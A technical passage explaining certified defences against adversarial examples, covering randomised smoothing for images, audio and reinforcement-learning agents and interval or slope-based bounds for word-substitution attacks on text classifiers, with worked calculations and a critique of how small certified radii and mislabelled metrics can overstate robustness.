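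### Certificates from random noise

A certificate avoids these problems because it covers every perturbation in the budget, including those nobody has thought of. The most widely applicable method for images is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label.

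An attacker who adds a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the top label has probability p among the original copies, its probability after the attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The label stays the most common one as long as this probability is above one half, which is true for every perturbation smaller than

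radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64 in L2 distance. The proof treats the classifier as a black box, so it holds for any network architecture, and masked gradients don't affect it.

The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Suppose the defender wants 99.9% confidence and every noisy copy gets the same label. The certified radius is then 1.23 with a thousand copies and about 1.9 with 100,000. Larger noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the picture harder to classify, so p falls.

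Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.9 brightness levels. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows an even change of less than half a level per number. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, such as a sticker or a slight rotation. It also ensures only that the smoothed label stays the same, even if that label is wrong.

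### Bounds for word substitution

For text, the defender can list the permitted replacements for each word and prove that no combination changes the label. Interval bounds can do this in a single calculation, even for the 3.7 quadrillion versions of the 20-word review described earlier.

Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word in a review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Three words can change, and their scores can range from 0.2 to 0.9, −0.1 to 0.3, and −0.4 to −0.2, respectively. The other words contribute 0.5. The lowest possible total is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the classifier calls every version positive.

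In a neural network, the program passes such ranges from layer to layer, and they grow too wide. If a value a lies between 0 and 1 and a later layer computes a − a, the true result is zero, but the interval method treats the two copies of a as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. Developers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which lowers their accuracy on unaltered inputs. In Bouri's comparison, a convolutional network trained this way classified 81.7% of unaltered film reviews correctly, compared with 89.7% after ordinary training. Under the PWWS attack, the network trained for narrow ranges kept 75.9% of its correct answers, while the ordinary network kept 0.6%.

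The June 2026 method by Bouri and colleagues limits how steeply a network's output can change and how quickly that steepness can vary. For a single input number, their bound is

change in output ≤ M|δ| + ½T|δ|²,

where M is the greatest possible slope and T the greatest possible curvature. With many inputs, the curvature limits form a three-dimensional table, or tensor. Training penalises both M and T.

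However, M is already the steepest slope anywhere in the permitted range, so the first term is a valid bound alone and the second can only loosen it. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0, with M = 2, T = 4 and δ = 0.45. The first term is 0.9, which is less than the lead, so the label is proven safe. Adding the second term raises the bound to about 1.3, which is more than the lead and too loose to prove this. Penalising curvature may still make a network more robust, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

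Those experiments don't measure proofs either. Bouri and colleagues report "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a network that sorts Yahoo questions by topic. This is the share of correctly classified questions that survived PSO, so it is only an upper limit on robustness. The network classified only 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly, so about 57% of all questions were classified correctly and survived the attack. The same figure for the team's earlier method, which limits only the slope, is 49%. For the convolutional network on film reviews, the earlier method did better under PWWS, with 69% against 64% for the new one.

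Any certificate of this kind covers only replacement words on the defender's list. Bouri and colleagues allow the eight nearest words in a set of word vectors, while their three attacks take replacements from other sources. The guarantee also doesn't cover added or deleted words. The list may include words that reverse the meaning, in which case the proof guarantees that the classifier will give the same output despite the reversal.

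### Bounds for sound and for agents

Randomised smoothing also works for sound, but its guarantee covers only tiny changes. For a five-second clip of 80,000 measurements between −1 and 1, with noise of σ = 0.01 and a top answer that gets 90% of the votes, the guaranteed radius is 0.0128. A change of that size, spread evenly over the clip, moves each measurement by about 1.5 of the 32,768 steps between silence and the maximum. It is 47 dB quieter than the noise the defender adds.

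A transcript is also much harder to certify than a label. If the recogniser gets each word right in 95% of noisy copies, independently, it gets a 20-word sentence completely right in only 36% of them. No transcript then reaches a majority, so the formula gives no guarantee. A defender can more easily certify a narrower output, such as whether the recording contains a given command. Echoes and loudspeaker distortion usually far exceed the radius, and so can the short sound that silences Whisper, because the sound's L2 size may reach 2.

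For an agent, the defender adds noise to every observation and records how often the return reaches a chosen threshold. The proof must allow for an attacker who reacts to the agent's actions, but the result has the same form. If the agent reaches the threshold in a share p of noisy episodes, it still does so under attack in at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

of them, where B limits the combined L2 size of all perturbations in the episode. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and B = 0.3, the guarantee is 75% of episodes.

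Long episodes weaken the bound quickly. Over 100 steps, a combined budget of 0.3 allows only 0.03 per step if the attacker divides it evenly. An attacker who may use 0.3 at every step has a combined budget of 3, and the guaranteed share falls to about one episode in a million. The bound covers only false observations, not a hostile opponent, a slippery floor or a falsified reward during training.

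### Are small budgets worth proving?

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) criticizes smoothing because the certified radii are typically too small to cover even changes people cannot see, and because the method needs a lot of computation. The examples above support this, especially for large photographs and sound. Attackers on the road or in a living room have no reason to keep their changes within those radii.

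The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that makes a certified defence give a wrong label with a valid certificate. The attack changes the picture smoothly, in ways that are hard to notice but larger than the certified radius. The certificate is mathematically sound, but it will mislead a user who takes it as a sign that the label is right.

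Defenders of certificates can reply that a proof is final, while attack-based scores have repeatedly needed correction. A small budget may also match the attacker's real limits. If a program accepts only words from a fixed list, the number of possible texts is finite and a proof can cover them all. If a sensor's maximum error is known, a bound on the agent's return covers the worst combination of errors without requiring a guess about what an opponent might do.

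The reply is convincing where something outside the model enforces the budget, such as an input filter or the physics of a sensor, but weak where the defender chose the budget because robustness within it could be proved. For a stop sign or a smart speaker, a strong adaptive attack under realistic conditions is more informative than a certificate for changes that no attacker would bother to make.

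Certificates also depend on the programs that compute them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers. Testers should therefore also run attacks within the certified budget, since one successful attack there would reveal an error in the proof or the software.
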